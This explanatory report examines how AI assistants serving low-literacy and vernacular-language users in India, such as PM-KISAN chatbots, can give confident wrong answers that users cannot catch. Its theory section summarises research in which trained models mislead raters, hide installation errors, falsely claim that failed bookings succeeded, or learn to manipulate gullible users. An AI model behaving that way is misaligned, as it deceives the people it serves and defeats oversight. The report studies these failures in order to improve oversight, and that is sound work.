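# AI alignment failures affecting low-literacy and vernacular-language users of AI assistants

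## Who these users are and what counts as an alignment failure

AI assistants now answer spoken questions in many local languages, and people who read little, or read no English, use them to ask about welfare payments, crops and illness. AI alignment is the effort to make such systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of that effort depends on users to notice wrong answers, report them and get their consequences undone. Low-literacy and vernacular-language users may find this hard. A low-literacy user cannot comfortably read or write a short text in any language. A vernacular-language user speaks or types to an assistant in a local language rather than English, whether or not they can read that language.

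PM-KISAN, an Indian central government scheme, pays farmers in instalments of Rs 2,000. Moneycontrol's *PM KISAN* (2026) reports that over 93.4 million farmers were due to receive the instalment of 30 October 2026. According to Apolitical, the scheme has its own chatbot, which takes spoken questions about why an instalment has not arrived. Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* describes a farmer in Biwan, a village in Haryana, who asked a different chatbot a similar question about stopped government payments. In a constructed example, a farmer asks a chatbot aloud in Hindi why his payment has stopped. It replies in a pleasant voice and good Hindi that the instalment is late across the whole district and he need only wait, but in fact his identity check has lapsed. Varshney's *PM Kisan 24th Installment* (2026) lists the usual reasons a payment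 stops: an unfinished identity check, a bank account not linked to Aadhaar (India's biometric identity number), or a faulty land record. Each problem needs a different fix, and waiting will not resolve any of them.

An office worker in Delhi who got the same reply could open the scheme's website, look up the payment, see that the assistant was wrong and file a complaint. The farmer may be able to do some or none of this, depending on which obstacles he faces.

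### Four conditions, four lost checks

Studies often merge four conditions under a label such as "low-literacy" or "underserved". They overlap in real people, but each removes a different check.

A farmer who cannot read any language hears the reply but has no text to go back to, and cannot compare it with a bank message or a status page. That comparison matters even when the official channel is wrong. In June 2026, a farmer in Maharashtra received an alert for one paisa, a hundredth of a rupee, instead of Rs 2,000. Bhatt (2026) reported in *Farmer gets alert for 1-paisa as PM-Kisan payout, govt calls it 'glitch'* that the full instalment had gone through. Someone who can read could find the error by checking the alert against the bank passbook, but someone who cannot would first have to find a person to read them.

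A farmer who reads Hindi but not English is at less of a disadvantage. He can reread the assistant's reply, show it to a neighbour and look for the same information in a Hindi newspaper. But he cannot check the reply against its source because, as Microsoft notes, officials usually write programme information in English. Linking to the guidelines, a common remedy for doubtful answers, doesn't help him because he cannot read them.

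The third condition is speaking a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech for training and testing models. This is unrelated to schooling, and a person who speaks such a language at home may hold a degree and read English newspapers. Jugalbandi, the chatbot in the Biwan story, turns a spoken question into text, translates the text into English, fetches information on the relevant scheme, translates the answer back and converts it to speech. If the first step gets a word wrong, the user gets a fluent answer to a different question. A user who only hears the reply never sees the English query, so he cannot check that the system transcribed his question correctly. Developers also have little material in the language with which to test the system.

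Other users are new to digital tools. A retired clerk may read both Hindi and English but not know that the assistant composes its replies rather than looking up his file, or that a thumbs-down button sends feedback to the developer. He also cannot easily tell a government website from a copy. Raj (2026), in *PM Kisan Fraud Alert*, describes fraudsters who target the scheme's farmers with fake text messages, WhatsApp messages and websites. The standard advice to check an answer online could therefore lead him to a fraudulent site.

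Merging the four conditions can make a study's result look broader than it is. Vandna, an 18-year-old university student who tried Jugalbandi in Biwan, typed a question in Hindi about scholarships, got a list and then asked about eligibility. She is a vernacular-language user, and so is a farmer in the same village who cannot read. A test on students like her would show how well the assistant handles Hindi but very little about whether the farmer can catch a mistake.

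### How many people

India's Periodic Labour Force Survey for 2025 put literacy at 81.1% of people aged seven and over, according to Banerjee (2026) in *In School For 5 Years, But Can’t Read Class 2 Books*, which leaves well over 200 million people not counted as literate. The survey covered 1,148,634 people in 270,472 households, but the National Statistics Office warns in its *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026) that a new sampling design means the estimates may not be strictly comparable with those of earlier years. In rural areas, 84.7% of men and 70.4% of women were literate in 2023–24, according to figures the government gave parliament, reported in India Today NE's *India's rural literacy surges to 77.5 per cent*. About three in ten rural women were therefore not counted as literate, about twice the share of rural men.

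These rates probably overstate how many people could read an assistant's reply and judge it. Banerjee reports that in the state of Telangana, pupils with five years of schooling fail to read second-year texts while the literacy rate rises; the survey count and the school assessments measure different things. The central government declares a state "fully literate" once 95% of its people aged 15 and over can read and write, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten states and UTs became fully literate since 2024* (2026), so one adult in twenty may be unable to read in such a state. Since August 2024, the official description of literacy has also included digital literacy, according to the Ministry of Education's *Elevating Literacy* (2024). The term now covers two of the four conditions, reading and familiarity with digital tools.

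The figures for English are older and rougher. Microsoft says 11% of Indians speak English and 57% speak Hindi. The History of English, a secondary source, puts the number of English speakers in the 2011 census at 128,539,090, between 10% and 11% of the population at the time. The census is fifteen years old and counted people who speak English, without testing whether they can read it. Even if these figures were off by several percentage points, the great majority of Indians would still be unable to check an answer against an English document.

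Speakers of low-resource languages are even harder to count. India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages, which the central government has a duty to promote. Gondi and Bhili are not among them. The Quint reports that speakers of scheduled languages made up 96.77% of the population in 2011, which leaves roughly 39 million people who speak other languages. That figure is only a loose guide to the number of low-resource speakers, because a scheduled language can also lack digital data. It may also be an undercount. Ganesh Devy, who founded the Bhasha Research and Publication Centre, says the census often records people under a scheduled language when they may speak another.

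There is no comparably solid figure for voice use. The nearest comes from a 2025 survey by an industry body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which found 958 million active internet users. *India's internet user base tops 950 million* (Sangani, 2026) reports that 44% of them had used AI features, but this category combines voice search with chatbots, image search and photo filters, so the figure doesn't show how many people talk to an assistant because they can't type. The survey's results on internet access, reported in IndianStartupNews, are more informative. About 579 million people, 38% of the population, were not active online, and 18% of users went online through someone else's phone. Nearly 80% of those borrowers lived in rural areas.

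### Who is missing from usage data

A large international study suggests that these users barely appear in the records of what people ask chatbots. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country, used software to identify the language of each conversation, and compared the share of users who mostly used English with estimates of how many people in each country know English.

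In Europe and the Americas, the share of chatbot users who mostly wrote in English was generally smaller than the share of people who know it, while in Asia and Africa it was larger. The researchers then compared how often each language appeared with the average score of 15 models in that language on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Languages with average scores below about 65 hardly appeared, typically less than a hundredth as often as English. African languages, which were almost absent from the conversations, averaged 41.3 in this comparison, against 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania and 64.6 for those of Europe and the Americas.

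Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and two explanations fit their findings. The people who took up the chatbot in Asia and Africa may have been mostly those who already knew English, in which case vernacular-language users are missing from the data. Or people with weak English may have used English because the chatbot served them badly in their own language. In that case, some vernacular-language users are in the data, but their difficulties look like those of English speakers who write unclear questions. The study has no record of which languages each user could speak or read, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

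The sampling removes more of these users, because the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than five conversations to concentrate on people who found the chatbot useful. That is sensible for a study of early adopters, and they acknowledge that it excludes a large fraction of users. But the rule leaves out people like a farmer who asks one question about one payment, gets a wrong answer and gives up. Among the users who remained, schooling was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. Borrowed phones distort the data further, since a grandmother's questions on her grandson's account are recorded as his.

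The data are from 2024, and models have since improved, particularly across languages, so fewer people may be missing from the logs now. But anyone who uses a chatbot's logs as evidence that its users are content, or that errors are rare, is still relying only on people who were able to use it. The others are also missing from training when developers adjust models using the ratings that users leave.

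### The terms, and three ways to get the farmer's answer wrong

An assistant that answers questions is aligned if it gives the true answer when it has the information and signals doubt when it does not. Oversight means the checks by which people notice, report and correct what an AI system does wrong. These people include testers at the company, clerks who read complaints and the farmer using the assistant. Verification, one part of oversight, means checking an answer against something other than the assistant that gave it, for example by ringing the agriculture office. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count as verification.

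Overreliance is following an assistant's advice when it is wrong, and experimenters measure it as the share of wrong answers that people follow. Suppose a farmer gets ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and acts on nine of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. His overreliance is 80%. His calibrated trust, which measures how well he tells good advice from bad, is the 90% of right answers he followed minus that 80%, or 10 percentage points. Calibrated trust is needed as a second measure because a farmer who ignored every answer would have no overreliance but would also get no benefit from the assistant.

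Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge an answer or a decision and have it corrected. Punjabi Jagran (2026), a Punjabi-language news site, reports on a PM-KISAN recipient whose payments stopped after 18 instalments. By his account, officials told him that he and his wife were both drawing the benefit, but according to the headline, he is unmarried. Knowing that the explanation is wrong does not help a man in his position unless an official corrects the record. The government told the upper house of parliament in December 2023 that farmers could complain through the scheme's website or a 24-hour automated phone line (Rajya Sabha, 2023). Contestability depends on whether a given person can actually get a correction through either route.

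In the constructed case, at least three faults could explain why the farmer heard that payments were late across the district.

The model may have lacked the knowledge, perhaps because its training data contained little about the scheme's identity checks or because the model handles the farmer's dialect poorly. Researchers call this a capability failure, and better data or a better model would fix it.

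The fault may also lie in what training rewarded. In human feedback training, developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate more highly, and raters who cannot check a fact may reward the answer that sounds most confident. A model trained this way can give a smooth explanation when the information it holds supports a different answer, or only "I don't know", which is an alignment failure in the strict sense.

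Errors can also come from a badly built service around a sound model. A chatbot cannot explain why a farmer's payment stopped unless it can look up his record. If an operator connects it only to general documents about the scheme but still invites farmers to ask about their own payments, the operator's design causes the resulting errors. Out-of-date documents can do similar damage, as can a translation step that drops a "not".

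A tester can often tell these apart using tests that the farmer, who hears only one reply, cannot run. She can put the question to the model directly, in writing, with the farmer's record attached. If the model answers correctly, the service is probably at fault. If it doesn't, she can ask the same question ten times. Ten different explanations suggest that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and if all ten sound equally confident, training has added a second fault. One wrong answer can therefore be both a capability failure and an alignment failure.

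In this report, "alignment failure" covers any confident wrong answer that training encouraged. It also covers wrong answers caused by a gap in knowledge or a fault in deployment, if the answer shows no sign of doubt and the user has no workable way to catch the error or get it corrected. A chatbot that tells a Gondi speaker, in Gondi, that it cannot handle the question has not helped, but it has not failed in this sense. This broad definition fits a question about oversight better than a narrow one, because a safety arrangement that relies on users to catch errors requires them to catch all three kinds. Some researchers would limit the term to faults in training and call the rest capability or service failures. That distinction is useful because the fixes differ. Retraining will not connect a chatbot to a payment record, for example.

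## Theory: what happens when users cannot judge the answers

The argument that users can correct an assistant's failures depends on four premises: the user detects that an answer is wrong, the user reports it, the report changes the system, and someone can undo the harm. These premises form a chain, since users cannot report an error they have not noticed. The first three mostly protect later users, and only the fourth helps the person who got the wrong answer.

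The farmer in the constructed case hears from the chatbot that payments are late across his district, when in fact his identity check has lapsed. He cannot read the scheme's status page, but he can ask a neighbour whether her instalment came. He can also wait for the next instalment, but by the time it fails to arrive he may no longer connect the failure with the chatbot. If the advice were about a crop he has grown for thirty years, he might spot an error at once. Users' ability to detect errors therefore varies with the subject, and it is probably worst for rules, doses and personal records, where the evidence is on paper.

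To report a wrong answer, a user has to know that he can, find the button or phone number, and perhaps explain the problem in writing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collects complaints that people make during a conversation instead, for example by correcting an answer or by repeating or rephrasing the question. A caller who cannot read can do that too, but when he repeats himself, the operator cannot easily tell whether the answer was wrong or the speech recogniser misheard him.

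User ratings can change how a model behaves, but they record users' approval rather than the accuracy of its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a tendency to please and agree with the user). The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update four days after its release began.

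As for the fourth premise, correcting a chatbot does not undo a missed sowing season or a dose already taken. The farmer still has to complete his identity check and get an official to deal with the payments he missed.

### How human feedback training works

Human feedback training usually begins with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. The developer has the model write two answers to the same question and asks a rater which is better. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score, r. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

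P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance is even when the scores are equal and approaches certainty as A's lead grows. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

This procedure does not directly measure whether answers are true. If raters can check the answers, true ones tend to win the comparisons and score higher. Otherwise, the higher scores go to answers that look right, for example because they are fluent or give an exact date.

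The last step can also exaggerate the raters' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the total to one, where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. In an invented example, a model initially explains a stopped payment confidently half the time and admits doubt the other half. Raters who cannot check the answers prefer the confident version three times out of four, so the reward model scores it higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. With β at 1, the trained model gives the confident answer 75% of the time. With β at 2, it does so 90% of the time, although raters preferred that answer only 75% of the time.

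Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour correlates positively with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers. They apply this to agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any behaviour that a tester can score. The size of the shift also depends on how varied the starting answers are. If the model nearly always gives the same right answer, training has little to amplify. The danger should therefore be greater in languages where the model is less reliable on facts, though the paper does not test this.

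### Raters who see part of the picture

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of the uninformed rater. The true value of the assistant's work, G, depends on everything that happened. The rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose the work with the higher expected value under that belief. A developer who trains on these choices as if the rater had seen everything ends up training for a different quantity, G_obs, which measures how good the work looks to the rater.

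The rater overestimates the work when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two failures by comparing the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best. In "deceptive inflation", the assistant looks better and the rater overestimates its work more. In "overjustification", the rater underestimates the assistant's work less, but the work is worse because the assistant sacrificed too much to make a good impression.

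The main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, that the best-looking behaviour is not truly the best, and that the truly best behaviour is not the best-looking. Under these conditions, the behaviour that training favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

They illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the rater. It can suppress error messages during the installation. When the log contains no message, the rater does not know whether the assistant skipped the step or tried, failed and hid the failure. If he thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training favours hiding. The researchers calculated how suspicious he must be before this stops, and in their simulations the assistant's behaviour switched at that point. In a second case, the rater is overly suspicious, and the assistant fills the log with detail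 he does not want because he would take silence as a sign that it had done nothing.

A payment chatbot can be in the same position. If it fails to find the farmer's record, it can admit that or give a general explanation about delays. The farmer hears only the reply. If he is trusting, he may rate the general explanation higher. If he is wary, he may prefer a long recital of the rules, which uses up his time on the call. Lang and colleagues were mainly concerned with work the user cannot see, such as web pages that ChatGPT reads and the user does not, but they see the same risk when a rater does not fully understand what he is shown. This applies to a farmer who cannot understand the English guidelines on his screen.

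A developer could try to correct for what the rater cannot see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training. This produced the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those results to luck. The method requires an accurate account of what the rater believes after each observation. Beliefs vary from person to person, so an account fitted to graduates in Bengaluru would probably be wrong for the farmer. Even with a perfect account, the rater's choices can fit more than one set of preferences. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a single rater with fixed preferences, so it shows that an incentive exists, but not how often real training produces the failure.

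### Experiments on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real people. They distinguish three kinds of reward: correctness, which the developer wants; approval from people with limited time; and the automatic score that stands in for that approval during training. They suspected that training on the automatic score would raise approval without improving correctness.

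In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training raised their approval of the model's answers by 6.0 percentage points with one reward model and 9.4 with another, while the accuracy of its answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. In a programming task with ten students, that share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's made-up evidence was also more convincing, and one reader cited statistics it had invented as a reason for agreeing.

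Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that the answering model lacked the information to choose correctly in roughly 86–88% of cases. The reward models had not seen the stories at all. They reran the set-up with the second reward model, using full stories and a newer answering model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

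The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the reward model has the material it needs to judge answers. It is more relevant to users who cannot read the source, because they are in much the same position as a judge who has a question and an argument but no story. The effect may still be milder than Wen and colleagues reported. When Chandna and colleagues again withheld the full stories from the newer model and its reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the score rose, so training stopped helping but did not clearly make the answers worse. Wen and colleagues also did not compare stronger and weaker raters, so their experiment gives no estimate for people who read little.

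Ordinary users differ from those paid raters, and the evidence on training with user feedback comes largely from simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message the user could not see. Users tended to mark it down for admitting the error. After training, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

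In another task, a simulated therapist, the model could win good ratings from some users by encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were open to this, it learned to identify them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers had made these users easy to identify by writing gullibility into the descriptions. But an assistant can always detect the user's language, and often their dialect. If speakers of one language rarely marked down false answers, training could make the assistant less truthful in that language alone, and the average rating would hide it, though Williams and colleagues did not test this.

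One remedy that may suit people who cannot read the source is to show raters a simulated outcome of the chatbot's advice before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. When ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below that of buying nothing. In one case the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper had asked for. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and real value both rose.

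The farmer cannot check the guidelines, but he will find out whether the money arrives. If the operator asked for his rating after the instalment date, the rating would reflect information he did not have at the end of the call. Reaching him again may be difficult, particularly if he borrowed the phone. Simulating the outcome avoids the second call, and Liang and colleagues argue that even inaccurate simulations remove the incentive to mislead, as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot told the user. Simulation would not give the model facts about the scheme that it lacks.

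### Raters and expressions of doubt

A listener who cannot read can still use a spoken admission of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that training data discouraged such admissions. In the English comparisons used to train one open reward model, people chose answers containing expressions of uncertainty 9% less often than plain ones. They did not prefer emphatic certainty either. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The study's American participants also took plain statements as confident, so an assistant can seem sure without saying that it is.

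That finding describes models from 2023 and earlier, but the bias has lasted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined and a current leader. All five tended to score a direct wrong answer above a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with that phrase, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias without retraining the models, by finding and removing the pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. They used an English phrase to find the pattern, so the repair may not work for expressions of doubt in Hindi or Marathi.

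Automated raters can instead favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated answers about images. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. A developer who replaces human raters with an automated one may therefore swap one bias for another. The farmer needs hedging specifically when the model is likely to be wrong, which a general preference for or against hedging does not provide.

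*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) covers English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, but no Indian language. Models were overconfident in all five languages, though they hedged more in Japanese than in English. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correction tuned on English will produce the right amount of doubt in other languages.

### Why the worse-served group can look better

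Developers can also use reports simply to see where an assistant is failing. The number they receive is

reported errors = answers × error rate × detection rate × reporting rate

In an invented example, Group A might be city users who read English, and Group B might be farmers who listen to answers in a local language.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 15% |
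| Wrong answers | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of errors that users detect | 50% | 10% |
| Share of detected errors that they report | 20% | 5% |
| Reports | 50 | 7.5 |

Group B gets three times as many wrong answers as Group A, but Group A files nearly seven times as many reports, so Group B looks better served if the developer only counts reports. Group A files one report for every 10 wrong answers, and Group B files one for every 200. The developer cannot estimate the number of errors from the reports without knowing each group's detection and reporting rates. The detection rate is especially hard to measure because someone has to find the errors that users missed.

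The same reversal can occur with other figures. If Group B receives three times as many errors as Group A, it looks better whenever the share of errors its users detect and report is less than a third of Group A's. The count can also mislead over time. If a local charity taught Group B to check answers with the agriculture office, and detection rose from 10% to 50%, reports would rise from 7.5 to 37.5. The assistant would be no worse, but a manager watching the count might think it was. The example leaves out correct answers that users report by mistake, which would make the count even harder to interpret.

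### Experts, automated judges and monitoring

A developer could reply that serious companies don't depend on farmers to find their mistakes. They can hire agronomists and welfare officers, test each release on questions with known answers, use other models to grade replies, screen replies with guard models and monitor live use. The rules of PM-KISAN are public, so an expert can check an answer about them without asking the farmer.

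This is a strong reply, as the invented example shows. Suppose a competent expert marks 400 randomly chosen answers from each group. She should find about 20 errors in Group A and 60 in Group B, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Her small sample would correctly show that Group B's answers contain more errors, whereas the users' reports suggested the opposite.

However, experts and tests can also miss problems. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. The trial users seemed to like the model, and although some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI released it anyway. Early usage and user feedback then helped expose the sycophancy within days.

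Automated judges can also miss what users notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers with and without a user's complaint, then picked out cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. In English conversations with real users, a strong automated judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases with one revising model and 54% with another. These figures are rough, because human checkers often disagreed with the software about which revisions had worked. Agreement was much better for errors the researchers had planted, and the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% and 80.9% of those cases.

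The developer's reply succeeds only if, for each language, the developer has experts who know the subject, the local rules and the language as users speak it. These experts have to compare the spoken question with the spoken answer, because an expert who sees only the English text in the middle of a translation chain will miss errors at either end. For a question about someone's own payment, they also need the payment record.

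The sample must include enough answers in that language. A language that makes up 1% of traffic would contribute about four answers to a pooled sample of 400. The experts must also catch most of the errors. If the experts marking Group B's answers caught only a third of the errors, they would report an error rate of 5%, the same as Group A's true rate.

Before automated judges or guard models take over any of this work, someone has to test them against such experts in the same language. Monitoring has to track outcomes, such as whether a payment arrived after the user followed the assistant's advice. Monitoring that relies on complaints and satisfaction scores again depends on users detecting and reporting errors.

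Even if all this were in place, it would replace users only in the first three premises. An expert who finds the error in the farmer's answer can get the chatbot fixed, but someone must still contact the farmer and help him correct his payments. That is possible only if the audit happens to include his answer. Marking 400 of Group B's 10,000 answers leaves 9,600 unexamined, of which about 1,440 are wrong.

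## Deployment records: government and welfare assistants in Indian languages

Indian officials regularly tell parliament how many questions the government's farm chatbots have answered, but there appears to be no published figure, in any language, for how many answers were wrong. This is true of the government-run Kisan e-Mitra and Bharat-VISTAAR, and of the earlier Jugalbandi.

### Jugalbandi

Volunteers brought the Jugalbandi assistant to Biwan in April 2023. It ran on WhatsApp and soon covered 10 languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes, according to Microsoft. That is less than 1%, though the developers may have loaded the popular programmes first. OpenNyAI, a group that works on access to law, developed it with AI4Bharat, a language research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The translation model came through Bhashini, which the government launched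 in July 2022 to supply language technology to anyone building services for Indians.

Pratyush Kumar of AI4Bharat told Microsoft that the models sometimes make errors, and that people needed to try different questions and flag the mistakes. The developers were therefore relying on the first two premises of the argument in the theory section, that users detect errors and that they report them. In Biwan, the users had help. Gram Vaani, a social enterprise that runs a voice platform for rural callers, was evaluating the chatbot through volunteers who work with villagers one on one. Abdullah Khan, a 26-year-old farmer, was also using it to look things up for other farmers. Feedback from these intermediaries is useful, but it is little evidence of what a villager would catch alone.

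Jugalbandi has since become a set of components for building other chatbots. OpenNyAI publishes the code for Jugalbandi Manager, which runs text and voice conversations on WhatsApp or a website, and for a tool that turns a plain-language description into a working chatbot. Gupta and Banerjee present the original as a reference solution, and Rathi and Banerjee's *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods* treats it as a case study in building shared public software. None of these accounts gives the number of villagers who used the WhatsApp service, and its current status is unclear.

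Anyone who builds on the code becomes responsible for testing it. Jugalbandi Manager uses Bhashini's speech models by default and can switch to Microsoft's Azure if Bhashini's fail. Two callers with the same accent could therefore reach different speech recognisers on different days, so testing only one recogniser would not show how accurately the other transcribes that accent.

### Kisan e-Mitra

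The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare launched Kisan e-Mitra in September 2023 to answer questions about PM-KISAN. The assistant first worked in English, Hindi, Odia, Tamil and Bengali, according to the ministry's answer to parliament, *Kisan e-Mitra* (2023). In February 2024 the non-profit Wadhwani AI and its partners rebuilt much of it, and it now works in eleven languages. Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* calls all eleven Indic, but one is English.

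The chatbot sorts questions into 49 categories and replies with prewritten templates filled in with the farmer's own data. A language model also helps answer, though Wadhwani AI does not explain how the work is split between the model and the templates. This design avoids one of the faults described earlier, because the chatbot can use a farmer's record instead of general documents about the scheme. It also makes the chatbot less likely to invent information. The chatbot is more likely to choose the wrong category and give an accurate reply to a question the farmer did not ask.

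Templates are also easy to check. With one per category, the ten Indian languages would need 490 translations, few enough for native speakers to read them all before launch. Wadhwani AI does not report whether anyone checked them.

The developers periodically turn the most common questions into buttons so that farmers do not have to type or speak. Written buttons are of little use to farmers who cannot read. If the speech recogniser regularly garbles a question in one dialect, that question will not show up as common and may never get a button.

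### Bharat-VISTAAR and the languages it speaks

Bharat-VISTAAR, which the government launched in February 2026, covers weather, pests and market prices as well as welfare schemes. The Free Press Journal reports that farmers can reach its voice assistant, Bharati, by dialling 155261 from any mobile phone, even a basic one. Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* lists ten central schemes at launch, including PM-KISAN, crop insurance and farm credit.

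An ordinary phone call reaches people whom WhatsApp does not, but it leaves them with only their memory of the answer. A WhatsApp voice reply stays on the phone, so a farmer can check it by playing it to a neighbour who knows the scheme.

Reports of the launch disagree about which languages were supported. Firstpost reported more than 22 regional languages, but the same article cited the ministry's plan to begin in Hindi and English. ICAR (2026), the government's agricultural research council, wrote that farmers would get information "in their own language" without naming any. The Free Press Journal told callers to use Hindi or English and said other languages would follow.

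Later evidence supports the shorter list, clearly confirming only Hindi and English. According to Tech Observer, the government told parliament that the service worked in those two languages and that it planned to add four more within three months and another five within six. More than four months after the launch, *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, still described Hindi as the only language added to English. Telangana did not sign an agreement to bring the chatbot and voice assistant into Telugu until 12 November, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

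Telangana's officials aimed to have a state website and Telugu app ready by about 3 December and a WhatsApp version by mid-January. They expect that adding the state's own schemes and farm circulars will take six months to a year. In the meantime, a farmer may be able to ask in Telugu about a Telangana scheme that the assistant has no documents on.

Some of the confusion may come from similar state services. Maharashtra has its own chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, which takes questions in local languages and dialects and shows where each answer came from so that farmers know they can trust it, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Showing the source helps farmers who can read its name and recognize it. On a phone line, the assistant would have to read the source aloud.

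### One question, step by step

Suppose the farmer in the constructed case asks in Hindi, "Meri kist kyon nahin aayi?" ("Why has my instalment not come?"). Jugalbandi, as Microsoft describes it, would pass his question through the steps below. The particular failures are invented.

When speech recognition turns the farmer's question into Hindi text, it might lose "nahin" ("not") on a bad line, leaving "Why has my instalment come?" The farmer would then hear an explanation of why the government pays farmers, and would probably realise that something had gone wrong. Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, counts this mistake the same as losing "meri" ("my"), since each is one word in five. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) makes the same general criticism of the measure. It draws on 10,934 recordings in Hindi,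 Telugu and Odia from farmers and extension workers (government farm advisers), and concludes that multilingual speech recognition is not yet accurate enough for reliable use in agricultural settings.

Training data is part of the difficulty. Amitabh Nag, who heads Bhashini, said in December 2026 that the programme had started with no data for low-resource languages. Field workers showed people pictures and recorded their descriptions, according to IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). That is a sensible way to begin, but people describing pictures are unlikely to mention things like a lapsed identity check.

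The next model translates the Hindi text into English. Hindi speakers use "kist" for a benefit payment, a loan repayment and an insurance premium. If the model translates it as "premium", the rest of the system will treat the question as one about crop insurance. The farmer might hear that his bank has not yet deducted the money. This mistake is harder to catch than the first, because the question and the reply are both about a payment.

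The service then searches its database for passages relevant to the English question. It may return last year's rules or a general notice about delays. If it identifies callers by phone number and the farmer has borrowed a phone, it may find the owner's record and tell the farmer that the instalment has arrived. If the search finds nothing, the response depends on the system's design. *Evolution of a farmer-facing chatbot* (Verma, 2025) describes a system built for Indian state governments in which the underlying model answers by itself when the database has no direct match. Unless the developers add a spoken warning, a caller would hear the same voice whether the answer came from an official rule or from the model's training.

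If the passage lists the three usual reasons a payment stops, the model should give all three in its answer or ask the farmer a question to narrow them down. Naming only one, such as a faulty land record, could send him to the wrong office. A chatbot that uses templates might choose the category for the date of the next instalment, and the farmer would hear a correct date and take it as a reason to wait.

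Translation back into Hindi can make a correct answer wrong. If "Your identity check is not complete" loses its "not", the user hears that the check is complete and will stop looking at the one thing that is wrong. A correct translation can also fail if it uses official Hindi that the user does not understand, such as "pramanikaran lambit hai" ("authentication is pending").

Finally, a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. It may run the digits of a helpline number together or mispronounce "e-KYC", the scheme's name for the identity check. The listener will at least know that he missed something and can ask again.

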